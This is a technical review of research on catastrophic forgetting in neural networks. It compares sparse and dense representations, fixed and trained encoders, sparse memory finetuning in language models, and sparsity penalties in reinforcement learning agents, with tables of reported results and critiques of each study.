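Theory covers the lazy regime better than the feature-learning regime. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) gives explicit bounds on forgetting for a two-layer network, in terms of its width, the number of tasks, the number of examples and the training time. The bounds hold only while the weights stay close to their initial values, and the paper leaves the feature-learning regime as an open problem.

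### Sparse data and sparse activations

Features that move may also come to overlap more. The synthetic experiments of Wasilewski and colleagues track this process directly, but there "sparse" describes the data. Each input mixes a few underlying features, and a fixed random network turns the mixture into the signal that the model receives. The model's own hidden code need not be sparse. In one version, it had to represent 50 underlying features in a layer of nine units, with no activation function to set any unit to zero.

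In such a bottleneck, features have to share directions, which is called superposition. Sharing causes little interference when two features rarely occur together, so the network stored features with more overlap when the data were sparser. Overlap dipped at the start of each new task and then grew again. The experiment varied the inputs and left the layer dense, so the greater overlap with sparser data is consistent with the finding that sparse activations reduce overlap.

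Overlap mainly harmed weakly represented features, and sparser data tended to produce stronger representations, so more overlap did not always mean more forgetting. The overlap score for a feature adds up the squared projections of all the other features onto its direction without dividing by their lengths, so doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the score. Part of the extra overlap under sparse data may therefore come from longer vectors.

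The study also measured retention by the length of a feature's vector, not by accuracy. A vector can keep its length and still rotate away from the readout weights that depend on it. The results come from training with replay on tasks that shared no underlying features.

### Holding the features in place

If feature movement causes forgetting, a learner could penalise that movement. SAGA, the method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Faber, Filus and Pawela, 2026), uses a sparse code to decide which movements to penalise. It works in four steps.

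1. At the end of each task, store a set of examples together with their current features.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on those features.
3. For each stored example, find the directions in which a small change in the features would change the sparse code most. Keep these directions and discard the autoencoder.
4. During later tasks, penalise movement of the example's features along these directions, and keep training the classifier on stored examples.

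The network stays dense under SAGA, so the experiment tests whether restraining features helps rather than whether sparse activations help. Faber and colleagues compared SAGA with plain gradient descent and three established replay methods. The classes arrived in ten groups, and the table gives mean final accuracy over three runs.

| Network and data | SAGA | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
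| Pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 63.9% |
| Pretrained, CUB-200 (birds) | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| Pretrained, ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 58.4% |
| From scratch, CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | 36.3% |
| From scratch, TinyImageNet | 28.3% | 32.4% |

The gains on pretrained networks are clear. In networks trained from scratch, SAGA had the least forgetting on TinyImageNet but still ended with lower accuracy, which would be expected if a network with poor early features needs to change them. Faber and colleagues caution that the pretrained and from-scratch networks also differ in architecture and data, so pretraining may not be the cause.

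SAGA also used more memory. In the pretrained tests, every replay method had a buffer of 500 examples, but SAGA kept an additional copy of the buffer after each task. Replay also accounted for much of the accuracy. On pretrained CIFAR-100, accuracy was 51.4% with the penalties from all past tasks but no replay, and 72.3% with replay and only the latest penalty.

The sparse code contributed less than the reported gains suggest. When Faber and colleagues replaced its directions with random ones, the pretrained networks still reached 71.7% on CIFAR-100, 70.7% on CUB-200 and 61.1% on ImageNet-R, beating the best conventional method on all three. On CIFAR-100, directions taken from the classifier's weights did better than those from the sparse code (77.3% against 76.1%).

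SAGA's penalty also shares a limitation with the tangent kernel, because it relies on slopes at the old features. A code unit that is off at those features has zero slope and adds nothing to the penalty, even if the features later move far enough to switch it on. Penalising changes in the sparse code itself would account for the switch. Faber and colleagues also tried this, and it had higher accuracy on pretrained CIFAR-100 (78.5%) but lower accuracy in the other four tests. The two penalties differed in strength, so the comparison does not show how much the missed switches matter.

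## Supervised learning with fixed and with trained sparse encoders

Supervised experiments with sparse features differ in whether the encoder stays frozen or keeps learning during the test. They also differ in learning rule, pretraining and number of passes through the data, so a gap between two published scores rarely has a single cause.

### Sharpening a network while it learns

French's activation sharpening of 1991 keeps every weight trainable. Each training example goes through four steps.

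1. Pass the input up to the hidden layer and pick the k most active units.
2. Calculate a sharper version of the activations. With a sharpening factor α, a chosen unit's activation a becomes a + α(1 − a), and any other unit's becomes a − αa.
3. Treat the difference between the sharpened and the actual activations as an error, and adjust the weights into the hidden layer to reduce it.
4. Carry out an ordinary step of backpropagation on all the weights.

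With α = 0.2, a unit at 0.5 gets a target of 0.6 if it is chosen and 0.4 if it is not.

French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations and then on a new one. He then counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the old associations. Standard backpropagation needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. Sharpening three worked less well than sharpening two, and sharpening four or more was worse than not sharpening at all. Eight units form 28 different pairs, so each of the eleven associations can have its own pair, but there are too few units for each to have its own unit.

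Relearning speed is an indirect measure of forgetting, since a network can get an old answer wrong and still relearn it quickly. Sharpening also changes more than activation overlap, because French's units were sigmoids and pushing their activations towards 0 and 1 flattens their slopes. It can therefore shrink both the encoder and readout terms of the kernel, and we cannot tell from the relearning savings how much each contributed.

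### A sparse layer that keeps learning

Bricken and colleagues' SDMLP is a modern version of Kanerva's memory in which the addresses of the storage locations are trained. A pretrained, frozen image encoder turns each picture into 256 numbers. These feed into one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units, of which usually ten are active, followed by a readout. Backpropagation trains the hidden layer and the readout throughout the test.

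Several constraints determine which units enter the top k. The input and each unit's incoming weights are vectors normalized to length one, all weights are non-negative, and there are no biases. A unit's activation before the top-k selection is then the cosine similarity between its weights and the input, so a unit can't be selected for every input just by having large weights. Training starts with every unit active and gradually lowers k, which lets all the units move towards the data before most of them become inactive.

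Bricken and colleagues first trained the hidden layer on encoded images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They then reset the readout and taught the network CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes through each pair. Removing the design's components one by one, with 1,000 units and ten active, gave these final accuracies:

| Change to the design | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
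| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| Top k kept at full strength, without subtraction | 38% |
| k small from the start | 35% |
| No length constraint on the weights | 20% |
| Biases in the hidden layer | 20% |
| Biases in the readout | 20% |

Three of the changes left the network at 20%, the score for classifying only the last two classes correctly. Without the length constraint, 13 units grew so dominant that they were active for many inputs from every task, and each new task overwrote them. With readout biases, training raised the biases of the current classes, which favoured those classes for every image. This is the constant overlap that a bias adds to any linear readout, although removing the readout bias did not help the other networks in the study.

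The number of active units per input explains little of the result. A network that also kept ten units active, but had none of SDMLP's other constraints, reached 29%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ReLU network. More than half of the first network's units were dead. Most of SDMLP's design serves to make different inputs use different units.

Pretraining the sparse layer had mixed effects. Some of the networks also used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and requires a signal when a task ends.

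| Network | Sparse layer pretrained | Sparse layer untrained at the start |
|---|---|---|
| SDMLP, 1,000 units, one active | 70% | 56% |
| SDMLP, 10,000 units, ten active | 71% | 77% |
| SDMLP with EWC, 10,000 units | 86% | 84% |

Bricken and colleagues describe performance as lower without pretraining, but it was higher for the large network that didn't use EWC. A small layer apparently needs pretraining to spread its units over the data, while a large one has enough units without it. The image encoder was pretrained in both cases. When they removed it and trained the large network on raw pixels, first from ImageNet and then from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 42%. Raw pixels were harder for any network of this kind, since one that saw all ten classes together reached only 53%.

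SDMLP is a trained sparse layer on a frozen encoder, the arrangement that the kernel favours. The study comes closest to testing a fully trained deep network in its failed attempts to train the image encoder together with the sparse layer.

### A fixed random expansion

A simpler design is based on the fruit fly's sense of smell. About 50 types of neuron carry an odour's signal to some 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which takes input from about six of those types, chosen at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells. In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021) turned this circuit into a classifier, the fly model. A fixed random matrix of zeros and ones expands the input about forty times, a top-k step keeps the largest sums, and a readout with one set of weights per class learns from the result.

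For an image of class j with features φ, the learning rule adds βφ to the weights of class j, where β is the learning rate, and leaves every other class's weights unchanged. It caps each weight at 1. The rule does not use backpropagation or an error. To classify an image, the model picks the class with the largest weighted sum.

This rule prevents overwriting whether or not the features are sparse, because no update changes a class's weights after its images have passed. The full rule also slowly decays all weights, but Shen and colleagues switched the decay off. Apart from the cap, each class's weights are a running total of its feature vectors, so the order of the classes makes no difference. The model can still misclassify an old image after learning new classes, because a new class's sum may now be larger. These errors come from competition between classes, and a model that learned all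 the classes together by the same rule would make them too.

Sparse coding helps by keeping the totals of different classes apart. According to a formula from Shen and colleagues, two inputs with cosine similarity s share roughly p^(1 − s) of their active units after a random Gaussian expansion in which a fraction p of the units is active. With p = 5%, inputs with a similarity of 0.8 share 55%, those with 0.5 share 22% and perpendicular inputs share 5%. The expansion therefore separates moderately similar inputs well and very similar ones much less.

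They also prove when this is enough. Suppose each class consists of at most N typical inputs, and any two typical inputs share at most a fraction f of their active units. The learned class averages then classify all of them correctly if f is below 1/N. With 5% sharing, that allows up to 19 typical inputs per class, however the labels are assigned.

Shen and colleagues tested the fly model on two datasets. MNIST-20 combines ten classes of handwritten digits with ten of clothing, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs. All models received features from the same kind of frozen, pretrained image encoder, and each class arrived separately, in a single pass. On MNIST-20, the fly model ended at 75% accuracy, at least 19 points above the other continual learners and 11 points below a network that had seen all the classes mixed together. Its accuracy on a task fell by an average of 7 points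 between the end of training on that task and the end of the experiment.

They then varied the features and the learning rule separately. The dense version only omits the top-k step, so this is one of the few supervised comparisons in which the encoder stays fixed and only its sparsity changes.

| Sparse features with | MNIST-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the true class only | 75% | 41% |
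| Logistic regression, which updates all classes | 54% | 21% |

With dense features, the two learning rules averaged 7% accuracy on MNIST-20, where chance is 5%. Sparsity greatly improved accuracy under both rules, and protecting the other classes' weights added about 20 percentage points.

The size of the gap is partly due to the choice of dense code. Its values lay between 0 and 1, so any two inputs had a large constant overlap that subtracting the mean could have reduced. The cap on the weights is another handicap. At the fly model's learning rate of 0.01, a unit with an average activation of 0.5 would reach the cap after 200 images, and each class had about 6,000. If the dense version used a similar rate, most classes would have ended with nearly identical weights. But logistic regression has no cap and still failed, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

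### Two scores on Split MNIST

Bricken and colleagues compared a fixed and a trained sparse encoder on Split MNIST, in which a network learns the ten digits two at a time. Both models had 10,000 hidden units and worked on raw pixels without pretraining. The fly model, whose encoder is fixed, scored 91%, and SDMLP, whose encoder is trained, scored 53%. Bricken and colleagues ran the fly model themselves, and Shen and colleagues did not test it on Split MNIST.

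Lan and Mahmood reprint the two scores in a table that wrongly marks the fly model as needing task boundaries, which would give it an unfair advantage. Its learning rule uses only the label of the current image, and Bricken and colleagues state that the model requires no task information. *Episodic looking* also treats it as having no information about task changes. The fly model's real advantage is that it uses the label to select which weights may change. SDMLP receives the same labels but lets each example lower the outputs of all the other classes.

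The amount of training also differed, as the fly model saw each image once while SDMLP made 500 passes through each pair of digits. This matters a great deal because long training on one pair gives a network more opportunity to overwrite what it learned from the others. Bricken and colleagues' ordinary ReLU network with 1,000 units scored 21% after 500 passes per pair, while Lan and Mahmood's scored 66.5% after one pass. With 10,000 units, Lan and Mahmood's plain network scored 62%, above SDMLP's 53%. The optimisers and settings differed between the two studies, but the 45-point gap between their similar dense networks is larger than the gap between the fly model and SDMLP.

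Other results make the fixed encoder's lead look smaller:

| Dataset and hidden units | Fly model | SDMLP, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 1,000 | 77% | 69% |
| Split FashionMNIST, 1,000 | 67% | 73% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Split CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 82% | 77% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 58% | 43% |

The fly model benefits most from extra units. Its random features cannot adapt to the data, so it needs many of them for some to be useful. When Bricken and colleagues added EWC to SDMLP, SDMLP overtook the fly model on CIFAR-10 but not on Split MNIST or on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 units. EWC partly freezes the network by penalizing changes to important weights, so this fits the view that a trained sparse layer loses some of its protection because its weights keep changing.

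### Learned for low interference, then frozen

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, trained an encoder specifically to support later continual learning and then froze it. This is an alternative to using either random features or features that keep changing.

Their network has an encoder followed by a small prediction network with two fully connected layers. Training repeatedly simulates the test. The prediction network learns from a stream of related examples while the encoder stays fixed. The algorithm then measures the error on both that stream and a random sample of other data, and adjusts the encoder and the prediction network's starting weights to reduce it. This favors encoders that let the prediction network learn the stream with little increase in error on other data.

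The features became sparse even though this objective has no sparsity term. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, an average input activated about 4% of the features, compared with 38% for an encoder from ordinary pretraining, and no units were dead. At test time, the encoder was frozen and only the prediction network learned, meeting new characters one class after another in a single pass. The prediction network retained more with this encoder than with an ordinary pretrained encoder or one trained using Liu and colleagues' sparsity penalty.

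This is good evidence that sparse features suit a frozen encoder, because the optimisation produced them without explicitly rewarding sparsity. It is much weaker evidence about encoders that keep learning. In every simulated stream, only the upper layers could cause interference, so the training did not optimise the encoder's own weights to be safe to update.

The part that learned had a hidden layer of its own, so it was not a linear readout either. Disjoint features protect only the weights leading into that layer, not its biases or the output weights above it. The starting weights were trained for the same purpose, so they may also have contributed to the result.

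### Freezing without sparsity

If the benefit comes from freezing the encoder, dense features should work as well. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case, an encoder that applies a fixed random transformation to the raw pixels, chosen before any data arrive. A simple classifier on top keeps a running mean of the features for each class and one covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. On standard benchmarks for online continual learning, this method made a single pass over the data, stored no examples, and beat methods that learned deep features during the stream.

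The random features are cosines of random projections, so almost all of them are nonzero for every input. Sparsity therefore cannot explain this success, but two other properties can: the encoder is fixed, and the classifier's means and covariance do not depend on the order of the examples. The covariance also lets the classifier give less weight to directions in which all the features vary together, which removes much of the overlap that a dense code would otherwise have. The comparison shows that a deep network learns poor features from a single pass over a changing stream, but not that random features are good in absolute terms.

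A readout trained by gradient descent does depend on the order of the data, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that sparsity then matters a lot. *Episodic looking* found a much smaller benefit. It tested several classifiers on the same frozen image encoder and also fine-tuned the encoder. The task was to distinguish two broad categories, such as fish and aquatic mammals, while new kinds of each arrived in three phases. The figures are means over four such pairs.

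| What learned during the test | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole encoder and its classifier | 78% | 16.0 |
| A linear readout from dense features | 80% | 6.4 |
| Class means of dense features | 81% | 2.3 |
| The fly model | 81% | 1.5 |
| SDMLP | 81% | 4.0 |

Freezing the encoder removed more than half of the forgetting, even with dense features and an ordinary linear readout. Sparse features reduced it further, but so did dense class means, and accuracy hardly differed. A sparse network with two trained hidden layers on the same frozen encoder forgot 10.1 points, more than the dense linear readout. (The paper describes SDMLP's hidden layer as a fixed random projection, although Bricken and colleagues trained theirs, so its score is weak evidence about trained sparse layers.)

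The task probably explains most of the disagreement with Shen and colleagues. Here every phase contained examples of both categories, so the readout was always trained to keep both outputs accurate. In Shen and colleagues' test, only one class was present at a time, and logistic regression could reduce its error by raising that class's output for every input. This change affects every old image when features overlap, but sparse features limit its spread.

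*Episodic looking* also found that the sparse codes of sharks and whales shared 82% of their active units, compared with 90% for two images of the same class. No readout can overcome this limit, because a random expansion can enlarge only the differences that the encoder provides. The fine-tuned encoder learned each new kind of animal or object better, reaching 90% at the end of that kind's phase, compared with 82% for the dense linear readout.

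### Sparse memory in language models

The memory layers that Lin and colleagues used bring the fixed sparse encoder into a large language model. They replaced the feedforward block in the twelfth of 22 layers with a table of a million slots, each holding a key vector and a value vector. For every token (a word or part of a word), the memory layer compares the current hidden state with the keys, selects the 32 best matches in each of four lookups and returns a weighted sum of their values.

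Pretraining sets all the weights, including the keys. Sparse memory finetuning then changes only the values of selected slots, while the keys, the layers that compute the hidden states and everything above the memory stay frozen. Updating 500 slots was enough for a single fact written out in 64 paraphrases.

The memory layer is a sparse linear approximator. Its features are the match weights, which a frozen encoder produces and all but a few of which are zero, and its output is a linear function of the values. If no token of a question and its answer activates a changed slot, the model's output stays exactly the same, however large the updates were. The updates do not affect how slots are chosen, so this protection cannot erode as it does when a sparse layer's incoming weights are trained.

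The resemblance ends when a question uses a changed slot. The remaining ten layers are frozen but nonlinear, so the effect on the answer need not be proportional to the change in the value. The kernel is then a sum over shared slots, each weighted by the match weights and by the overlap of the backward signals from those layers. Some sharing is necessary, because learning a new fact can improve the answer to a question only if the question uses slots changed by that learning. Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the paraphrases of its fact typically shared 100 to 500 slots.

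Sparse activation alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. Training every slot that a batch activated taught the model the new facts about as well as training only selected slots, but caused more forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and many inputs activate them. The method therefore ranks the active slots by how often the current batch activates them and how rarely a sample of ordinary pretraining text does, and trains only the highest-ranked. In terms of the kernel, it drops the slots through which an update would most affect other text. Using the new questions instead of ordinary text as the comparison sample led to more forgetting, so the method depends on having a representative sample of what it should protect.

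The sparse method used plain gradient descent, which also reduced forgetting in the baselines but made them learn less. With this optimiser, the best low-rank (LoRA) run scored 0.58 on the new facts, and its NaturalQuestions score fell from about 0.14 to 0.09. Full finetuning scored 0.65 on the new facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01. Sparse finetuning exceeded 0.7 on the new facts.

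The follow-up *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method works on a model that was not pretrained with a memory. The researchers added memory layers at three depths of a half-billion-parameter model, trained the new layers on general conversations, and then finetuned selected values on four-option medical exam questions. They measured forgetting with general knowledge questions and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

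| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory beside the original blocks | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory in place of the original blocks | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

The added memory caused almost no forgetting, but it also gained only about half as much on the medical questions as LoRA did, so some of its advantage may come from learning less. Lin and colleagues' comparison is stronger here because their sparse method matched the others on the new material. The variant in the third row had equally sparse updates but lost nearly eight points of general knowledge, probably because removing the original blocks had discarded knowledge before the medical training began. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not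 separate the effect of local updates from that of this first stage.

One variant also trained a single number per memory layer that scales the layer's whole output. Medical accuracy rose to 37.8%, but general knowledge fell to 22.3%. The drop is only suggestive because the scores varied by almost two points between runs, but it is what the kernel predicts for a weight that every input shares.

It is also unclear which rule for choosing slots is best. Gupta and colleagues compared Lin and colleagues' ranking with one that measures how far a slot's share of all reads exceeds its usual share. The new rule generally kept perplexity lower, while the old one preserved more general knowledge. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, the model forgot slightly more under the new rule when it learned one set of facts, but the rule helped stabilise it on another.

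Gupta and colleagues also used AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, for all their training. They set the gradients of unselected slots to zero and describe those slots as frozen for that step, but momentum from earlier steps and weight decay can still change them. Unless their code prevented this, the updates changed more slots than were selected. Lin and colleagues started with the same optimiser and found that switching to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further.

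## Reinforcement learning with sparse features learned online

In 2018, Liu and colleagues trained their sparse features in advance on a fixed batch of data. An agent that learns everything online must train its encoder on whatever states the current policy visits, and each change in the features alters the value estimates and therefore the policy. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tested whether the same penalties would still produce sparse features under these conditions and whether the agents would earn more reward.

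Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton trained the encoder and readout of a DQN agent together on Mountain Car and Catcher. The network had the same hidden layers as in the 2018 comparison (32 ReLU units, then 256) and a readout without a bias. The agent used a target network and learned from random batches drawn from a replay buffer of past experience. They compared plain DQN with seven variants, six of which came from that comparison. The seventh applied the clipped penalty to the mean activation of the whole layer instead of each unit. For each method, they picked the settings that earned the most reward in a search with 30 runs per combination, then ran those settings another 500 times.

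In Mountain Car, the agent lost a point on every step except those that ended at the goal, so its total over 200,000 steps shows how often it reached the goal. For Catcher, the table gives the total reward over 500,000 steps.

| Method | Mountain Car: normalised overlap | Live units | Goals reached | Catcher: normalised overlap | Live units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0.64 | 29 | 1,115 | 0.38 | 155 | 11,658 |
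| Dropout | 0.53 | 164 | 1,030 | 0.42 | 243 | 9,566 |
| Clipped penalty, per unit | 0.65 | 21 | 1,131 | 0.34 | 158 | 11,730 |
| Clipped penalty, whole layer | 0.63 | 21 | 1,130 | 0.25 | 198 | 11,869 |
| ℓ1 on activations | 0.63 | 18 | 1,128 | 0.15 | 38 | 10,666 |
| ℓ2 on activations | 0.22 | 22 | 1,401 | 0.30 | 119 | 11,875 |
| ℓ1 on weights | 0.45 | 208 | 1,406 | 0.56 | 161 | 11,371 |
| ℓ2 on weights | 0.34 | 117 | 1,367 | 0.40 | 182 | 11,747 |

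Only the ℓ2 penalty on activations gave clearly sparser features than plain DQN on both tasks. In Mountain Car, the evidence that sparsity helps was mixed. The three methods with the lowest overlap reached the goal 23% to 26% more often than plain DQN, but the network with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights did just as well with twice the overlap of the sparsest network.

The pattern does not hold in Catcher. The sparsest network earned 9% less reward than plain DQN. The two best methods beat DQN by less than 2%, and the ℓ2 penalty on weights also gave a small gain, although its features were slightly denser.

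### Dead units and misleading counts

A dead ReLU unit has a slope of zero for every input, so prediction errors no longer change its incoming weights. It can recover only if the layer below changes enough to switch it on. In Mountain Car, plain DQN ended with 227 of its 256 units dead.

Dead units make the raw count of shared units a misleading measure of sparsity, because two inputs to a network with 20 live units can share at most 20. In Mountain Car, the clipped penalty lowered the average count from 17.9 to 13.3 by leaving fewer units alive, and two inputs still shared about the same fraction of the live units. The ℓ1 penalty on weights raised the count to 93.7, five times plain DQN's, but its normalised overlap was lower because seven times as many units were alive.

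Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton therefore prefer the normalised measure, but their discussion does not always match their table. They write that the ℓ2 penalty on activations increased the raw overlap in Mountain Car, but in the table it fell from 17.9 to 4.5. They also describe the ℓ1 penalty on weights as one of the two sparsest methods in Mountain Car, although the ℓ2 penalty on weights had less normalised overlap.

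Normalised overlap can itself make features look better separated than they are. Suppose live unit j is active for a fraction p_j of all inputs, and n units are alive. An input then activates Σp_j units on average, and two inputs share Σp_j². The normalised overlap is Σp_j²/n, but interference depends more directly on the share of one input's active units that another input also activates, which is

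Σp_j² / Σp_j ≥ √(normalised overlap).

The two sides are equal when all live units are active equally often. A normalised overlap of 0.22 therefore means that inputs share at least 47% of their active units on average. The share is at least 80% for plain DQN in Mountain Car and at least 39% for the sparsest network in Catcher. These experiments compared heavy overlap with moderate overlap, so they give little evidence about the near-complete separation that tile coding provides.

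The clipped penalty had done much better when features were trained in advance. In Mountain Car, Liu's frozen features had a normalised overlap of about 10% and 124 live units, compared with an overlap of 65% and 21 live units when Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton trained features online. They chose the penalty's strength to maximise reward and may have ended up with a weak setting, so their result does not prove that the penalty fails online.

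They suggest that sparse features help only if training does not leave many units dead, which would explain why the network with 38 live units did poorly in Catcher. But the sparsest network in Mountain Car did very well with 22 live units, fewer than plain DQN had, and dropout kept 243 units alive in Catcher yet earned the least reward. The number of units an agent needs probably depends on the task. Catcher's state has four dimensions, while Mountain Car's has two.

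Dead units may matter more when training continues through many tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) studied agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In every setting with ReLU units, the fraction of dormant (silent or nearly silent) units rose from task to task. Resetting them kept the fraction near zero. In Mountain Car, many units were silent from the start because the observations barely vary under a random policy. That may have contributed to Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton's low counts of live units, but the 208 live units under the ℓ1 weight penalty show that low counts can be avoided on this task.

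### Less help from the replay buffer

A replay buffer reduces forgetting by mixing old experience into each update. If sparse features also reduce forgetting, an agent with them should lose less performance when the buffer shrinks. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tested this by retuning every method at each buffer size and running it 500 times. The table shows goals reached for Mountain Car and total reward for Catcher.

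| Task and method | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, plain DQN | 143 | 973 | 1,115 | 1,063 | 696 |
| Mountain Car, ℓ2 on activations | 531 | 1,334 | 1,401 | 1,424 | 1,437 |
| Mountain Car, ℓ1 on weights | 753 | 1,286 | 1,406 | 1,407 | 1,348 |
| Mountain Car, ℓ2 on weights | 534 | 1,322 | 1,367 | 1,316 | 1,103 |
| Catcher, plain DQN | 1,529 | 3,375 | 8,711 | 11,091 | 11,658 |
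| Catcher, ℓ2 on activations | 3,606 | 5,482 | 9,277 | 11,417 | 11,875 |
| Catcher, ℓ1 on activations | 1,273 | 2,237 | 7,121 | 10,377 | 10,666 |
| Catcher, clipped penalty per unit | 3,996 | 4,377 | 8,968 | 11,308 | 11,730 |

DQN with an ℓ2 penalty on activations outperformed plain DQN at every replay buffer size on both tasks, and its lead in Catcher was largest when the buffer was small. But it still depended on replay. In Catcher, it scored 30% as much with 100 stored steps as with 80,000, compared with 13% for plain DQN.

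With the smallest buffer, updates come from a short run of similar states, so interference should be worst. The sparsest method from the first table did not perform best on either task at this size. In Mountain Car, the denser network with an ℓ1 weight penalty did best, and in Catcher, an ℓ1 penalty on activations did worse than plain DQN. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton reported overlap at only one buffer size per task, so the sparsity of the retuned networks at other sizes is unknown.

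In Mountain Car, plain DQN reached the goal 38% less often with a buffer of 80,000 steps than with one of 5,000, while DQN with an ℓ2 penalty on activations kept improving. A larger buffer mixes experience more thoroughly, so reduced forgetting of recent lessons can hardly explain the whole difference. Old experience from poor policies may also slow the plain agent's learning.

### Sparsity through lateral inhibition

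Rafati and Noelle (2019), in *Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning*, built sparsity into the network from the start instead of penalising activity. They drew on lateral inhibition, in which active neurons in the cortex suppress others nearby. Their network has one hidden layer and handles each input in three steps.

1. Compute every hidden unit's weighted sum and find the k-th and (k+1)-th largest.
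2. Subtract a value between those two from all the sums, so that k sums are positive and the rest negative.
3. Pass the results through a sigmoid shifted so that the k winners have activations above 0.27 and the losers have activations below it.

They set k to 10% of the units, or 22 of 220 in Puddle World. The losing units' activations and slopes are not exactly zero, so the protection is incomplete, but these units can keep learning, unlike dead ReLU units. As the incoming weights grow, the activations move towards 0 and 1, as in French's sharpening, so both terms of the kernel can shrink for inputs with different winners.

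Rafati and Noelle trained all the weights online with Sarsa, one step at a time. In Puddle World, they ran each type of network 20 times and then tested it from every starting point outside the puddles. The network with inhibition reached the goal from 99.9% of them, compared with 99.0% for an ordinary network of the same size and 93.3% for a linear one without hidden units. It also found better routes, and its total reward differed from the optimum by less than one point on average. In Acrobot, only the network with inhibition learned the optimal policy, and in Mountain Car, its values were closest to the correct ones. Rafati and Noelle reported no averages over repeated runs for these two tasks.

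Unlike the 2018 experiments, this one trained the encoder and readout together without a replay buffer, so it is a closer test of sparse features learned online. But Rafati and Noelle did not measure overlap or interference, and their input code itself gave some protection against interference. Each coordinate activated a small group of neighbouring input units, so positions far apart in both coordinates shared almost no active inputs. For such positions, the factor x · z + 1 in the encoder term was close to 1, so the term came mainly from the hidden biases. This may be one reason the ordinary network did so well.

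### Interference in the readout and below it

Sparse top features reduce interference in the readout but can leave it in the layers below. How much this matters in practice depends on how much interference each part causes. Liu, White and colleagues (2020) measured interference in the two parts separately in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*.

They defined interference as the drop in a policy's expected return after an update, so it is negative when the update helps. The policy always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and they estimated its expected return by running it in a simulator before and after the update. Since helpful and harmful updates can cancel in an average, they reported the mean of the worst 10%.

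The layer test split each training step in two, first updating all the hidden layers with the readout fixed, then updating the readout with the hidden layers fixed. The task was Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The figures are means over ten runs.

| Training | Interference from hidden layers | Interference from readout |
|---|---|---|
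| Ordinary | 5.05 | 18.23 |
| Smaller step size for the readout | 3.83 | 14.05 |
| Clipped sparsity penalty | 3.48 | 5.09 |

Readout updates interfered more than three times as much as updates to the hidden layers, even with the smaller step size. The sparsity penalty cut readout interference by 72% and hidden-layer interference by 31%. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a measure that is easier to compute, the rise in squared temporal-difference error after an update. Under ordinary training, interference was again higher in the readout than in the hidden layers (1.02 against 0.22), but with the penalty it was lower (0.08 against 0.12).

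This qualifies Lan and Mahmood's objection that sparse activations are less useful once the encoder learns. They correctly identify a source of interference that sparse activations may leave in place, but they do not show that it is the largest. In Cart-pole, most of the damage came from the readout, which sparse features protect best, so these features remained valuable in a network that trained every layer. The objection is stronger once the readout is sparse, because the remaining interference is then divided more evenly between the readout and the encoder, and further sparsity in the readout can remove less of it.

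The layer-by-layer kernel formula suggests why the readout might interfere more. In the hidden layers only, the formula multiplies the activation overlap by the overlap of the backward signals. For example, if two inputs have an activation overlap of 80% and a backward overlap of 50% in a hidden layer, the product is 40%.

The test covers one simple task and measures damage immediately after each update, but harm from shifted thresholds in the hidden layers may appear only many steps later. The result is therefore better evidence of the size of immediate interference than of how well the network retains old knowledge through a long change of task.

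### What else changes interference

In their 2023 follow-up, Liu and colleagues mainly measured interference as the rise in squared temporal-difference error. A measure based on returns misses updates that damage the value estimates without immediately changing the policy. The researchers held the policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time, averaged the interference within each stretch, and then averaged the 10% of stretches with the most interference. Among agents with target networks, those with more interference fell further below their earlier best performance.

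In these experiments, with hidden layers of 64 to 512 units, wider networks showed more interference. This seems to conflict with the idea that unrelated updates cancel in wide networks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of width on relative interference. All the networks used Adam with the same step size, and changing each weight by a given amount can move the output further when there are more weights.

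Target networks also had opposite effects on interference in the two studies' Cart-pole experiments, increasing it in 2020 and reducing it in 2023. Part of the reduction may come from the newer measure, because a target network keeps the targets fixed while the measure compares errors. Without a target network, an update can raise the error by moving either the estimate or its target. But agents with target networks also lost less of their earlier performance, so the measure cannot explain the whole reduction.

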